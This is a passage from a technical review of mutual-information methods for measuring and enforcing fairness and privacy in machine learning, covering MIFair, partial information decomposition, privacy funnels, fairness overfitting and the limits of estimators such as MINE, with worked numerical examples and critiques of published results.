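The user chooses the positive weights λ₀ and λ₁. Each measure is zero exactly when its criterion holds. Three yes-or-no attributes produce eight groups and 28 pairs to compare, and the template reduces these comparisons to one number.

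That figure enters training as a penalty, again with weight η. Neural networks learn from small batches of records, so MIFair recomputes the penalty for each batch:

1. For every record in the batch, note the group and the model's probability for each possible decision.
2. Add up these probabilities within each group and divide by the size of the batch. This gives an estimated share for every combination of group and decision.
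3. Insert the shares into the formula for mutual information.
4. Add η times the result to the batch's prediction error, and adjust the model's weights to reduce the total.

Suppose a batch has four applicants from each of two groups. The model gives approval probabilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 in group 1 and 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 in group 2. The averages are 0.6 and 0.4, so the penalty, the mutual information between decision and group, is 0.029 bits. For equal opportunity, the calculation uses only the qualified applicants.

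Computing the penalty from probabilities instead of yes-or-no decisions lets it change smoothly with the weights, which training requires. But equal average probabilities do not guarantee equal approval rates. If everyone in group 1 has a probability of 0.55, while half of group 2 has 0.95 and the other half 0.15, both averages are 0.55 and the penalty is zero. A lender who approves everyone above 0.5 then approves all of group 1 and half of group 2, and the mutual information between decisions and group is 0.311 bits.

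Monnier and colleagues estimated mutual information by counting instead of using learned estimators because counting takes little compute and avoids lower bounds, which can be unstable and underestimate the true value. However, every batch needs enough members of every group. In a batch of 500, a group that makes up 1% of the data has about five members. If a quarter of them are qualified, the equal-opportunity penalty for that group is computed from about one person.

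### Tests on census records and faces

The tests on Adult use sex, race and relationship status, each with two values, which gives eight groups. Monnier and colleagues trained a small neural network with each of three penalties over a range of η values and averaged the results of five runs. Their benchmark was a maximum gap of 20 points between any two groups, a threshold practitioners often accept.

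An η of about 0.16 met the benchmark for statistical parity. Equal opportunity needed about 12.6, some 80 times as much, and the unpenalised model already met the benchmark for equal accuracy. Equal opportunity is harder to achieve because only about a quarter of the people in Adult have high incomes, and the penalty can use only their data. The equal opportunity results were weakest for the non-white groups. *Properties of fairness measures in the context of varying class imbalance* (2024) also reports that equal opportunity is more sensitive to class imbalance than equal accuracy is.

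Experiments on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, test whether the method works when the sensitive attributes are visible in the input but not listed. The attributes are male or female, and "chubby" or not. When the task was to classify hair as blond, brown or black, the strongest penalty cut the statistical-parity measure by 96%, and accuracy fell by 9.1%, the largest loss at any setting. A milder penalty would lose less accuracy and still remove much of the dependence. Parity is a doubtful goal here, though, because if a larger share of the women than of the men in the photographs are blond, a model that satisfies it must get some people's hair colour wrong.

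Another experiment on Adult penalised only unequal accuracy. Accuracy became nearly equal across the groups, but the gaps in the rate of positive predictions barely improved and the equal-opportunity gaps grew substantially for some pairs. This can happen because only 11% of women in Adult have high incomes. A model that predicts a low income for every woman identifies none of the high earners among them, yet is right about 89% of women. If it is also right about 89% of men, the accuracy penalty is zero.

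The absolute values in these tests are hard to trust. With eight groups and no penalty, the statistical-parity measure reportedly starts at 0.0037. But Kamishima and colleagues' results for logistic regression on the same dataset imply about 0.03 nats for sex alone, and adding race and relationship status cannot lower that. Perhaps the reported values are averages over the groups rather than sums. The preprint also compares starting values across criteria and concludes that the model is less biased in accuracy (0.0019) than in approval rates (0.0037). But it states in a footnote that such values are not directly comparable, and the version in EURECOM's repository omits the comparison.

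### An impossible entry in the comparison with a rival method

Monnier and colleagues also compare MIFair with a 2020 method by Cho, Hwang and Suh. The 2020 method uses kernel density estimation, which smooths a model's scores into a continuous curve, to penalise gaps in approval rates directly. Its measure, DDP, adds up the distances between each group's approval rate and the overall rate. The comparison uses the Adult dataset, with 20 groups defined by sex and race.

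| Penalty strength, as a share of the maximum | Accuracy: MIFair, kernel-density method | DDP: MIFair, kernel-density method | Mutual information: MIFair, kernel-density method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.846, 0.846 | 1.10, 1.10 | 0.0283, 0.0283 |
| 50% | 0.834, 0.760 | 0.610, 0.021 | 0.029, 0.32 |
| 75% | 0.827, 0.676 | 0.541, 0.086 | 0.012, 0.035 |
| 90% | 0.788, 0.602 | 0.191, 0.081 | 0.0045, 0.0054 |

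Monnier and colleagues conclude that each method does better on its own measure and that MIFair is more accurate. But the mutual information of 0.32 cannot be right if it describes the same predictions as the DDP of 0.021. When the groups' distances from the overall rate add up to only 2.1 percentage points, mutual information can be at most about 0.03 bits, whatever the groups' sizes. The copy in Monnier and colleagues' institutional repository has the same entry, so the problem isn't limited to one version. The value is probably too large by a factor of ten or more. With any value consistent with the DDP, the kernel-density method would roughly match or beat MIFair on MIFair's own measure in that row.

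A model that always predicts a low income would be right about 75% of the time on Adult, and the kernel-density method is less accurate than that at the two highest strengths. This suggests unsuitable settings more than a weakness of the method, so the table is poor evidence that MIFair is better.

Two methods can still rank differently on DDP and mutual information, mainly because DDP counts every group equally, however small, while mutual information weights groups in proportion to their size.

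### Small groups and single scores

Take the lender who approves 60% of group 1 and 40% of group 2, and suppose that group 2 makes up only 5% of applicants. The overall approval rate is then 59%, and

I(A;D) = H(0.59) − H(0.6) = 0.97650 − 0.97095 = 0.00555 bits

The measure was 0.029 when the groups were equal in size. It is now four fifths lower, although the gap is still 20 points and a member of group 2 has the same chance of a loan as before.

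To see why, one can write mutual information as a weighted average. For each group, take the Kullback-Leibler divergence of its decisions from those of all applicants, and weight it by the group's share:

I(A;D) = 0.95 × 0.0003 + 0.05 × 0.105 = 0.00555 bits

The divergence for group 2 is 0.105 bits, higher than the 0.029 it would be with equal groups, because the overall rate is now almost the same as group 1's. But multiplying by group 2's share of 0.05 reduces its contribution to the total to about 0.005 bits, so a penalty based on the total pushes training much less toward closing the gap. In CelebA, there are hundreds of times as many women who are not chubby as women who are. If a group makes up one in 500 of the data, a 20-point gap of this kind contributes about 0.0002 bits, so we can infer little from the 96% cut in the total about how chubby women fared.

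Normalisation does not solve the problem. Dividing by H(D), as Monnier and colleagues suggest for comparing criteria, gives 0.0057. Kamishima and colleagues' normalised index does somewhat better because H(A) also shrinks when the group is smaller, but it still falls from 0.029 to 0.0105.

Mutual information can also rank two models differently from the largest gap in approval rates. Suppose that two large groups each make up 47.5% of applicants and a small one makes up 5%. One model approves 60% of both large groups and 40% of the small one. Another approves 65% and 55% of the large groups and 60% of the small one. The first model is fairer by mutual information, with 0.0055 bits against 0.0072, but its largest gap is 20 percentage points and the second model's is 10. Monnier, George and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Base Metric*, examine the general problem of how to combine many gaps into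 one score. They find that most work on intersecting groups reports the worst gap by default, and argue that anyone who combines gaps should justify their method, since each method gives priority to a different pattern of disadvantage.

An auditor who wants to protect small groups could report each group's divergence without weighting it by size. However, a rate estimated from a small group, say 20 people, is uncertain. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) criticises existing metrics that "lower the fairness bar" for smaller groups to make estimation possible. It proposes setting a minimum level of performance for every group and using hypothesis tests to check whether the data are compatible with that minimum.

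With eight groups, the total mutual information does not show which groups differ. Reporting each group's divergence shows that, but not which groups are disadvantaged, because divergences are never negative. The simplest remedy is to publish the approval rates alongside the mutual information. Kamishima and colleagues' table partly does this by including a signed gap between groups.

### Dependence that a lender or employer can justify

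Mutual information counts all dependence between decisions and a sensitive attribute equally, including dependence that the law permits. In US employment law, an employer can defend a practice that disadvantages one group by showing that it is a business necessity. For example, a fire service may test whether applicants can carry a person out of a building, even if fewer women pass. But in *Griggs v. Duke Power*, the Supreme Court rejected aptitude tests that were not related to the job.

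One reply is to condition on the job-relevant feature. If J is the result of the strength test, I(A;D|J) measures whether men and women with equal results get different decisions. *Uncovering algorithmic inequity* (2026) takes this approach, proposing a framework based on conditional mutual information for detecting and reducing hidden discrimination.

*Fairness Under Feature Exemptions* (Dutta, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2020) shows that conditional mutual information can indicate bias even when the sensitive attribute has no influence on the decision. Suppose an interview score J is the sum of a candidate's ability and a bonus for being male, each independently 0 or 1 with equal probability. A company subtracts the bonus and hires on ability alone, so sex A has no influence on the decision D. But among candidates with a score of 1, those with ability are all women and those without are all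 men, so the decision reveals the candidate's sex completely. Half of all candidates have that score, and I(A;D|J) is 0.5 bits.

To separate such cases from real discrimination, Dutta and colleagues use partial information decomposition. It splits what two variables J and D together reveal about A into four parts, none of them negative:

- **unique information in D**, which J does not provide;
- **unique information in J**, which D does not provide;
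- **redundant information**, which either of them provides alone;
- **synergistic information**, which only the two together provide.

There are several definitions of these parts. The one that Dutta and colleagues use starts from unique information:

Uni(A:D|J) = min I_Q(A;D|J)

The minimum is over all joint distributions Q that preserve the observed relations between A and D and between A and J, while the relation between D and J can vary. Minimizing removes the information about A that comes only from combining D and J, and the other three parts then follow from the definition of mutual information. In the interview example, the unique information is correctly zero because the decision alone contains no information about sex.

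Unique information fails on a different example. An online platform shows an advertisement for a programming job to men with strong coding skills and to women with weak ones. Half of each sex sees it, so I(A;D) and the unique information are both zero, even though skilled women never see the advertisement. Conditional mutual information given coding skill is one bit, so it detects the problem.

Dutta and colleagues prove that no measure based only on observed data can meet all six conditions they consider desirable. They construct a measure that meets all six, but it requires a causal model that includes unobserved factors. An auditor without such a model has to choose which kind of mistake to risk. Dutta and colleagues also treat the set of job-relevant features as given, so someone still has to decide which features belong in it.

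### Why the criteria conflict

Hamman and Dutta (2024), in *A Unified View of Group Fairness Tradeoffs Using Partial Information Decomposition*, apply the same decomposition to the fairness criteria themselves. In place of the job-relevant feature they use the true outcome Y. They consider statistical parity, equalized odds and predictive parity, under which people who receive the same decision have the same chance of being qualified, whatever their group. The gaps are:

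Statistical parity: I(A;D) = Uni(A:D|Y) + Red

Equalized odds: I(A;D|Y) = Uni(A:D|Y) + Syn

Predictive parity: I(A;Y|D) = Uni(A:Y|D) + Syn

Red and Syn are the redundant and synergistic information that D and Y carry about A. Four hiring examples, each with two equal-sized groups, isolate the parts. All gaps are in bits.

| Who gets the job | Part involved | Statistical parity gap | Equalized odds gap | Predictive parity gap |
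| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone in the privileged group and nobody else; qualification is unrelated to group | Unique to the decision | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Exactly the qualified; qualification matches group in 90% of cases | Redundant | 0.53 | 0 | 0 |
| Qualified members of the privileged group and unqualified members of the other; qualification is unrelated to group | Synergistic | 0 | 1 | 1 |
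| People chosen without regard to group; qualification matches group in 90% of cases | Unique to the outcome | 0 | 0 | 0.53 |

The known conflict between the criteria follows in one line. What the true outcome reveals about the group is a property of the data, and no model can change it:

I(A;Y) = Red + Uni(A:Y|D)

Redundant information counts towards the statistical parity gap, and information unique to the outcome counts towards the predictive parity gap. If qualification rates differ between groups, at least one of these gaps must be above zero. When a model satisfies equalized odds, the two gaps add up to I(A;Y), so reducing one raises the other by the same amount.

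For sex and income in Adult, I(A;Y) is 0.037 bits. Hamman and Dutta trained a neural network with penalties for the three criteria. With the statistical parity penalty alone, 0.012 bits were redundant and 0.024 were unique to the outcome. With all three penalties, all 0.037 bits were unique to the outcome and the other parts were zero, which is also what a model that gives everyone the same answer would produce. The results do not include accuracy, so it isn't clear whether the model trained with all three penalties still predicts income well enough to be useful.

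The decomposition explains the conflict but does not resolve it. A lender whose decisions contain only redundant information can argue that it approves exactly the people who repay. But the redundant part reflects past discrimination if Y records past decisions instead of repayment, or if one group repays less often because lenders charged it higher interest. This is the negative legacy that Kamishima and colleagues described but did not address.

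### Fairness that does not carry over to new data

All these penalties act on training data. Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, tested whether the resulting fairness holds for people the model has not seen. They used COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, and defined the fairness generalisation error as the gap in average predictions between groups on new data minus the same gap on the training data.

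An ordinary neural network and three networks with fairness penalties, including the Prejudice Remover, all had a noticeable error of this kind, especially with little training data. Some penalties reduced it slightly, but others increased it, sometimes to twice that of the ordinary network. A developer who reports the training figure can therefore overstate the benefit of a penalty.

Laakom and colleagues also prove upper limits on the error, and here mutual information has another use. It measures how much the trained model W depends on the particular inputs and group labels V in its training set. In its simplest form, with n₀ and n₁ people in the two groups and n in total, the limit is

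error ≤ √( (n/2) × E[(1/(n₀ + 2) + 1/(n₁ + 2))²] × I(W;V) )

where E is the average over possible training sets. The less a model depends on its particular data, the lower the limit. Imbalance between the groups raises it. For 1,000 people, the expression in the inner brackets is 0.004 if the groups are equal and 0.020 if one of them makes up 5%, so the limit is five times as high for the same I(W;V). This version is hard to compute for neural networks, but a refined one followed the measured errors closely in the experiments.

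In response to this result, Laakom and colleagues tried a simple remedy of drawing half of every training batch from each group. The table gives the gap between men and women on new COMPAS data.

| Penalty | 250 training records, ordinary and balanced batches | 2,500 training records, ordinary and balanced batches |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct penalty on the gap | 0.056, 0.042 | 0.026, 0.003 |
| HSIC, another measure of dependence | 0.101, 0.059 | 0.098, 0.008 |
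| Prejudice Remover | 0.128, 0.106 | 0.136, 0.126 |

When data are plentiful, balancing cuts the gap roughly tenfold for two of the penalties. The theorem does not quite explain this, since balanced batches reuse the same few people and leave n₀ and n₁ unchanged. Part of the benefit may come from balancing making the penalty larger. A group that is 5% of the population makes up half of a balanced batch, which raises a mutual-information penalty on the lender with rates of 60% and 40% from 0.00555 back to 0.029 bits.

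The Prejudice Remover gains little, however. Its gap on new data stays around 13 points with ordinary batches, and ten times as much training data does not reduce it. Overfitting normally shrinks with more data, so the main problem in this test was probably that the penalty was too weak to close the gap in the first place. *A differentiable and uncertainty-aware mutual information regularizer for bias mitigation* (Incremona, Pozzi and Tessera, 2026) reports substantial reductions in bias with little loss of accuracy, using a newer penalty from the same family.

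## Data representations that hide a sensitive attribute, and what samples can prove about them

A fairness penalty such as the Prejudice Remover's constrains only one decision rule, so a lender has to train each additional rule with its own penalty. Alternatively, an encoder, usually a neural network, can first turn each record X into a representation Z that carries little information about the sensitive attribute A. Decision-makers then use Z alone, and by the data-processing inequality, none of their decisions can carry more information about A than Z does. Researchers use this approach for both privacy and fairness, with almost the same formula. In both cases, the guarantee is only as reliable as the estimate of I(A;Z), which has to come from a finite sample.

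### The privacy funnel

Makhdoumi, Salamatian and colleagues (2014), in *From the Information Bottleneck to the Privacy Funnel*, considered a person who gives data to an analyst in return for a service. The data are correlated with something the person wants to keep private, and the analyst is both the legitimate recipient and the potential attacker. The privacy funnel chooses the release Z that solves

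minimise I(A;Z) subject to I(X;Z) ≥ R

where R is the amount of information about the data that the release must keep. This reverses the information bottleneck, an older method that compresses X as far as possible while preserving information about a second variable.

Makhdoumi and colleagues gave a simple algorithm for data with a limited number of values. It starts by releasing X unchanged, then repeatedly merges the two values whose merger reduces the leakage most. It stops when any further merger would reduce I(X;Z) below R.

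Suppose X is a person's district, one of four with equal populations, and that 90%, 70%, 30% and 10% of their residents belong to group 1. With R set at 1 bit, the algorithm makes two mergers:

| Release | Information kept about district, in bits | Leakage about group, in bits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All four districts | 2 | 0.325 |
| Districts 1 and 4 merged | 1.5 | 0.059 |
| Districts 1 and 4 merged, 2 and 3 merged | 1 | 0 |

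The last row is an example of perfect privacy, which *Bottleneck Problems* (2020) defines as a release that contains some information about the data and none about the attribute. The algorithm found the optimum here, but the funnel is not a convex problem, so in general a series of locally best mergers can miss it.

### One loss for two aims

Merging values one pair at a time is impractical for records with a dozen columns. *A Variational Approach to Privacy and Fairness*, by Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund, sets out two related problems that a neural network can handle. Y is the outcome to predict, such as whether an applicant repays a loan.

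Conditional privacy funnel: minimise I(A;Z) subject to I(X;Z|A) ≥ r

Conditional fairness bottleneck: minimise I(A;Z) + I(X;Z|A,Y) subject to I(Y;Z|A) ≥ r

Both constraints count only useful information that the sensitive attribute does not already provide. The extra term in the fairness problem removes any information Z retains about the record beyond the attribute and the outcome.

Three steps lead from these problems to a loss that a network can minimise:

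1. Turn the constraint into a weighted term. For privacy, the objective becomes I(A;Z) − λ I(X;Z|A), where a larger λ puts more weight on usefulness.
2. Eliminate I(A;Z). The encoder sees only X, so I(A;Z) = I(X;Z) − I(X;Z|A). Substituting this, and doing the same for fairness, gives
   - privacy: I(X;Z) − γ I(X;Z|A)
   - fairness: I(X;Z) − β I(Y;Z|A)

   where γ and β each stand for λ + 1.
3. Replace both terms with variational bounds. An upper bound on the first is the average divergence between the encoder's output distribution for a record and a fixed reference distribution q(Z), usually a standard Gaussian. A lower bound on the second comes from a decoder, a network that predicts X or Y from Z and A.

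Dropping constants, the privacy loss for a record x with attribute a is

D_KL(p(Z|x) ‖ q(Z)) − γ ln q(x|a,Z)

averaged over the encoder's random noise. The fairness loss has β ln q(y|a,Z) as its last term instead. Apart from one change, these are the losses of standard models that compress their input and then reconstruct it or predict a label. The change is that the decoder also receives A.

This is enough to discourage leakage, because each nat of information about A in the representation adds a nat to I(X;Z) without improving the second term, since the decoder already has A. But the effect is weak when γ is large. A decoder that is given a person's sex still needs their occupation to reconstruct the record, and a representation that stores occupation also reveals something about sex.

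Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues prove that the weighted form of their privacy problem is the original funnel with a restricted weight. The original minimises I(A;Z) − α I(X;Z), and their version corresponds to α = λ/(λ + 1), which is always below 1. This excludes α = 1, where the original objective reduces to −I(X;Z|A) and does not penalise leakage.

### Hiding an attribute and treating groups equally

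If I(A;Z) is zero, every decision made from Z alone satisfies statistical parity. Every such decision satisfies equalized odds only if I(A;Z|Y) is zero, and I(A;Z|Y) can be large even when I(A;Z) is zero. In Hamman and Dutta's example, an employer hires the qualified members of one group and the unqualified members of the other. The hiring decisions would be perfectly private if released as Z, but they violate equalized odds as badly as possible. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues therefore give a third objective, which replaces I(A;Z) with I(A;Z|Y), for users who want equalized odds.

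Privacy and fairness also differ in what counts as success. A patient who wants to hide a diagnosis is satisfied if nobody can infer it. A job applicant's sex is usually known, and fairness depends on how the employer treats her. The fairness bottleneck trains its encoder alongside a predictor that takes A as an input. If A is sex, a lender that deployed this predictor would be using sex directly, however well Z hides it. To benefit from Z, the lender has to train a new classifier on Z alone or change the old one's inputs.

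### Tests on census and court records

The main privacy test uses the 45,222 records in the Adult dataset, with sex as the sensitive attribute and two numbers representing each record. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues varied γ from 1 to 50 and compared their method with two earlier ones, the privacy-preserving variational autoencoder (PPVAE) and the variational fair autoencoder (VFAE). The attack uses a random forest, a classifier that averages many decision trees, to try to recover sex from the representation.

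| Method | Attacker's accuracy | Estimated leakage in bits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conditional privacy funnel | 0.60 to 0.64 | 0.01 to 0.08 |
| PPVAE | 0.79 to 0.93 | 0.29 to 0.63 |
| VFAE | 0.81 to 0.95 | 0.28 to 0.44 |

About 67% of the people in Adult are men, so an attacker who always guessed "male" would score 0.67. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for the large difference between the methods. The encoders of the two earlier methods take sex as an input, so they can add information to the representation that the rest of the record does not contain. Much of the improvement may therefore come from withholding sex from the encoder. Withholding it would not be enough on its own, because Adult's other columns include the values "husband" and "wife".

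The attacker's accuracy is below 0.67 partly because a random forest with default settings grows each tree until it fits its training data almost perfectly, including the noise. An attacker who guessed "male" at random 67% of the time would be right in 0.67² + 0.33² = 56% of cases, and a forest trained on pure noise would probably score between 56% and 67%. The observed range is what one would expect whether the representation reveals nothing about sex or a little.

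Increasing β in the fairness bottleneck on the Adult dataset made classifiers trained on the representation more accurate, but widened the gap between men's and women's rates of positive predictions. It had no clear effect on equalized odds. On COMPAS, with race as the attribute, the equalized-odds gap grew with β. At β = 34.8, a logistic regression trained on the representation predicted reoffending with 63% accuracy, and the rates of positive predictions for the racial groups still differed by 16 percentage points.

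### Funnels leak more than bottlenecks

De Freitas and Geiger (2022), in *FUNCK*, compared the whole family of objectives under equal conditions. They trained more than 6,000 models on four datasets (Adult, COMPAS, a Dutch census and a set of credit-card clients) and attacked each representation with both a logistic regression and a random forest. They also proposed a combined objective that rewards information about the record and about the outcome:

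minimise I(A;Z) − γ I(X;Z|A) − β I(Y;Z|A)

Setting β to zero gives the conditional privacy funnel. With suitable weights, a slightly more general formula covers the fairness bottleneck too.

The fairness bottleneck consistently leaked less about the sensitive attribute than the privacy funnel did, despite the funnel's name, because the bottleneck keeps only what helps to predict one outcome. This makes its representations close to useless for any other task. The funnel keeps as much of the record as it can for unspecified future uses, and most of a record is related to the attribute in some way. The combined objective fell between the two, and the journal version, *Trustworthy Representation Learning via Information Funnels and Bottlenecks* (de Freitas and Geiger, 2025), reports that it "frequently outperforms existing approaches".

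De Freitas and Geiger found "substantial information leakage" from the encoded records and state that the methods do not guarantee any individual's privacy. Larger representations risked more leakage without much gain in accuracy. Differences between methods were hard to see on small datasets, and on one with 1,000 records no method learned anything useful. If the attribute and the outcome are strongly correlated, removing information about the attribute can also remove information about the outcome.

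The predictor that comes with these models takes the sensitive attribute as an input, coded 0 or 1. Setting this input to ½ for everyone, instead of the true value, consistently narrowed the gap between groups while maintaining accuracy. A lender that did this would not need to ask applicants for the attribute.

### The one-to-one objection

The funnel measures usefulness by I(X;Z), but Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) object in *Summary Statistic Privacy in Data Sharing* that this can be high for a release that nobody can use. If each distinct value in a dataset is replaced with its own arbitrary code, the codes still identify the original values, so the mutual information is as high as it could be, but an analyst without the codebook can't interpret them. The rewired panel of buttons had the same defect, since it kept its 2 bits even when no button did what its user wanted.

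Scrambling also leaves I(A;Z) unchanged, so the funnel gives the scrambled file the same scores for usefulness and danger as the original. Both scores assume that the reader knows which code stands for which value. That is a sensible assumption about an attacker, who may find out, but a poor one about an ordinary user.

The objection is weaker against the fairness bottleneck, because a yes-or-no outcome allows only two labellings and a few known cases are enough to tell which one applies. It is also weaker against the trained versions than against the theory. A decoder network has to reconstruct the record from Z, and it would do badly on new records, with a high loss, if the code were truly arbitrary. So in practice, training optimises how well one particular kind of decoder can recover the data, which is closer to usefulness than mutual information is.

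For their own method, Lin and colleagues instead measure how far the data would have to move, on average, to turn the original distribution into the released one. This distance would generally be large if a company's release swapped high and low incomes.

### Whether a measured guarantee carries over

All of these scores come from particular samples. Zamani, Sadeghi and Skoglund (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Adaptive Learning Under Privacy and Fairness Constraints*, ask what a limit on leakage implies for new data, especially when developers keep updating a model on the same records. Let W be the released model, n the number of training records, and ε the limit in nats on what W reveals about all their sensitive attributes together. For a loss between 0 and 1, the expected difference between the loss on the training data and on new data is at most

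√( ½ min{ H(Y), H(Y|A) + ε/n } )

The term H(Y|A) is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the attribute is known. Limiting leakage about A does not stop a model from memorising that part. If the outcome matches a person's group in 90% of cases, H(Y|A) is 0.325 nats, and the limit stays at √(0.325/2) = 0.40, or 40 percentage points, even with no leakage and unlimited data. As Zamani and colleagues point out, this means only that the privacy or fairness constraint cannot rule out overfitting, not that the model overfits. The formula also covers only losses computed from the model and Y. An ordinary classifier's errors depend on a person's features too, so the features would have to count as part of Y, which raises the limit further.

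When developers update a model repeatedly, the total leakage budget is the sum of the budgets for each update, provided that each budget counts what the update reveals given everything released before it. Measuring each update separately can miss leakage. Suppose one update publishes a random bit, and the next publishes whether that bit matches a person's group, coded 0 or 1. Neither update reveals anything about the group on its own, but together they reveal it. Validation scores broken down by group also count as releases if anyone uses them to choose the next model.

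Zamani and colleagues treat the reliability of a measured fairness score as a separate problem. A model can reveal nothing about the sensitive attributes of its training set and still be so closely fitted to the other features that its small gap between groups disappears on new data. Their limit on the expected difference between the two gaps is

(1/p₀ + 1/p₁) × √( (κ + ln 2) / 2n )

where p₀ and p₁ are the groups' shares of the population and κ limits the information in the model about its training features and attributes combined. With κ at 10 nats, a developer who wants this limit to be 5 percentage points needs about 34,000 records if the groups are equal in size. If one group makes up 5% of the population, the number rises to about 950,000. The result resembles the limit on fairness overfitting that Laakom and colleagues proved, and it penalises small groups for the same reason.

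### Dependence that comes from chance

To use any of this, somebody has to put a number on the information. For a decision and a few groups, the plug-in estimate will do, but it is too high on average, because random variation makes groups look different even when a lender treats them identically. When decisions and groups are independent, the average excess is approximately

(groups − 1)(outcomes − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits

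for N records. With eight groups, two outcomes and 256 records, this is

7 × 1 / (2 × 256 × 0.693) = 0.020 bits.

A perfectly even-handed lender would therefore appear, on average, to have two thirds of the mutual information of the lender who approves 60% of one group and 40% of another. In about one sample in twenty, chance alone would produce 0.040 bits or more. MIFair's batch-by-batch penalty has a milder form of this bias because it adds up probabilities instead of yes-or-no decisions. The bias is inversely proportional to the number of records and falls to 0.0005 bits at 10,000.

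If an auditor computes I(A;D|J) with ten levels of a job-relevant feature J, the bias is ten times as large as without conditioning, or 0.20 bits for the same 256 records. This approximation is unreliable when some combinations of A, D and J have almost no members, but the bias remains a concern.

To check the estimate, the auditor shuffles the group labels among the records at random, recomputes the estimate and repeats this a thousand times. The shuffled data have no real dependence, so the results show what chance produces in a sample of that size and composition. For the conditional version, the auditor has to shuffle within each level of J.

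A guarantee that holds for any distribution requires far more records. *Confidence Intervals for the Mutual Information* (2013) derives how many are needed to keep a plug-in estimate within a chosen distance of the true value. For eight groups, two outcomes, 95% confidence and a margin of 0.02 bits, its worst-case formula gives about 35 million records. A refinement that uses the observed frequencies gives tighter intervals.

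### Neural estimates and the ln N limit

Counting does not work for a representation made of continuous numbers, since no two records have exactly the same one. The leakage of 0.01 to 0.08 bits on Adult comes instead from MINE, short for mutual information neural estimation, which Belghazi and colleagues introduced in 2018. It trains a network T to give high scores to real pairs of attribute and representation, and low scores to pairs that somebody has mixed up at random. For any T,

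I(A;Z) ≥ average of T over real pairs − ln(average of e^T over mixed pairs)

in nats. The better the network, the closer the right-hand side comes to the true value.

For the lender with approval rates of 60% and 40%, the best possible T is ln 1.2 = 0.182 for the combinations of group and decision that occur more often than independence would predict, and ln 0.8 = −0.223 for the others. With these scores, the formula gives the exact value, 0.020 nats (0.029 bits). A half-trained network whose scores are half that size gives 0.022 bits, which underestimates the same lender's dependence by a quarter.

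The inequality holds for true averages. With a finite sample, the estimate can also come out too high, either because the network has memorised the sample or because the second average is unstable. That average is of exponentials, so a few mixed pairs with very high scores can dominate it. *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators* (Song and Ermon, 2019) proves that under some conditions the variance of MINE and similar estimators grows exponentially with the true mutual information. It also shows that existing estimators failed basic consistency tests, including that processing the data should never raise the estimate and that combining independent pairs of variables should give the sum of their separate values. Song and Ermon's own estimator reduces the variance and had a better balance of bias and variance on standard benchmarks.

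McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, prove that no method can use N samples to guarantee a lower bound on mutual information greater than the order of ln N. The result applies to any method that promises its bound will hold with high probability, whatever the distribution.

Mutual information can never exceed the entropy of either variable, so the argument begins with entropy. Suppose a sample contains 1,000 records, all different. They might come from a source with unlimited variety, or from one with 20 million equally likely values, which would produce a repeat in 1,000 draws only about 2.5% of the time. The sample cannot distinguish the two, so a reliable lower bound on the entropy must be at most ln 20,000,000 = 16.8 nats. The general limit for N records is ln(2kN²), where k is a constant that determines how often the limit holds,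 and k = 10 gives the figure in the example. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) restates the theorem for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, with a limit of ln N. The number of samples needed to establish a given amount of information therefore grows exponentially with that amount.

How much the theorem matters depends on the size of the quantity being measured. A binary attribute has at most 1 bit of entropy, and ln 45,222 is 10.7 nats, so the theorem does not prevent measuring leakage about sex on Adult. The information that a representation keeps about a whole record can be much larger, as can κ in Zamani and colleagues' limit. A developer would have to control κ by design, for instance by adding noise in training, because it could not be measured from any sample.

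Kumar and colleagues' two extreme privacy scores for handwritten digits differ by 414 nats. If that difference is accurate, the less noisy images contain at least 414 nats of information about the originals. But they used 5,000 samples, and ln 5,000 is only 8.5, so the figure may be about right, but it rests on their Gaussian model rather than on what the samples alone can establish.

### Why a failed attack does not certify privacy

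When one classifier fails to recover a sensitive attribute from a representation, another may still succeed. In the COMPAS experiments, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues included a 2013 method called Learning Fair Representations. A logistic regression predicting race from its output was right 51% of the time, the same as always guessing one answer, but a random forest using the same output was right 99% of the time. For PPVAE and VFAE, the logistic regression reached at most 62% and the random forest at least 96%. An auditor who tried only logistic regression would have approved all three methods.

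On Adult, the forest failed and MINE also gave a low value. The leakage is probably small, because estimation is fairly easy when the representation has only two dimensions and the attribute has two values. These results don't prove that it is small, since MINE's network is in effect another attacker and its lower bound, like Kumar and colleagues', can be far below the true value.

The first term of the training loss, the average divergence from the reference distribution, is an upper bound on the leakage I(A;Z), because it is at least I(X;Z), which is at least I(A;Z). The bound requires no assumption about the attacker, provided that the released representation includes the encoder's random noise and the average divergence over the sample is close to the true average. But it limits all the information in the representation, not only the information about A. Certifying a leakage of at most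 0.08 bits this way would require a representation that contains at most 0.08 bits about the entire record, which would make it nearly useless.

Even an exact value would leave the attacker's prospects uncertain. Makhdoumi and colleagues prove that when an attacker's cost never exceeds L, observing Z reduces the expected cost by at most

2√2 × L × √I(A;Z)

with the mutual information in nats. If the cost is 1 for a wrong guess and 0 for a right one, a leakage of 0.01 bits limits the gain in accuracy to 24 percentage points. At 0.08 bits the limit is 67 points, which is no limit at all for an attacker who starts at 67%. To hold the gain to a single point by this formula, the leakage would have to be below 0.000018 bits. For a release with just two values, the chance bias of a plug-in estimate from all 45,222 records is already 0.000016.

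Average leakage can also hide how unevenly the risk is spread. A release that revealed the sex of one randomly chosen person in 90 with certainty, and nothing about anyone else, would have a leakage of 0.01 bits. It would raise the best attacker's accuracy by less than half a percentage point, but it would reveal the sex of about 500 people in the Adult dataset with certainty.

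## Privacy leakage in bits and an attacker's chance of guessing

Mutual information can also rank two releases the wrong way round for someone who worries that an attacker will guess a secret. The computer scientist Geoffrey Smith gave an example in 2009, which Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018), in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*, use to argue that mutual information is a poor measure of leakage. The secret X is a 16-bit number, such as a key, and all 65,536 values are equally likely. There are two ways to release something about it:

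- The all-or-nothing release publishes X if X is divisible by 8, and otherwise publishes the number 1.
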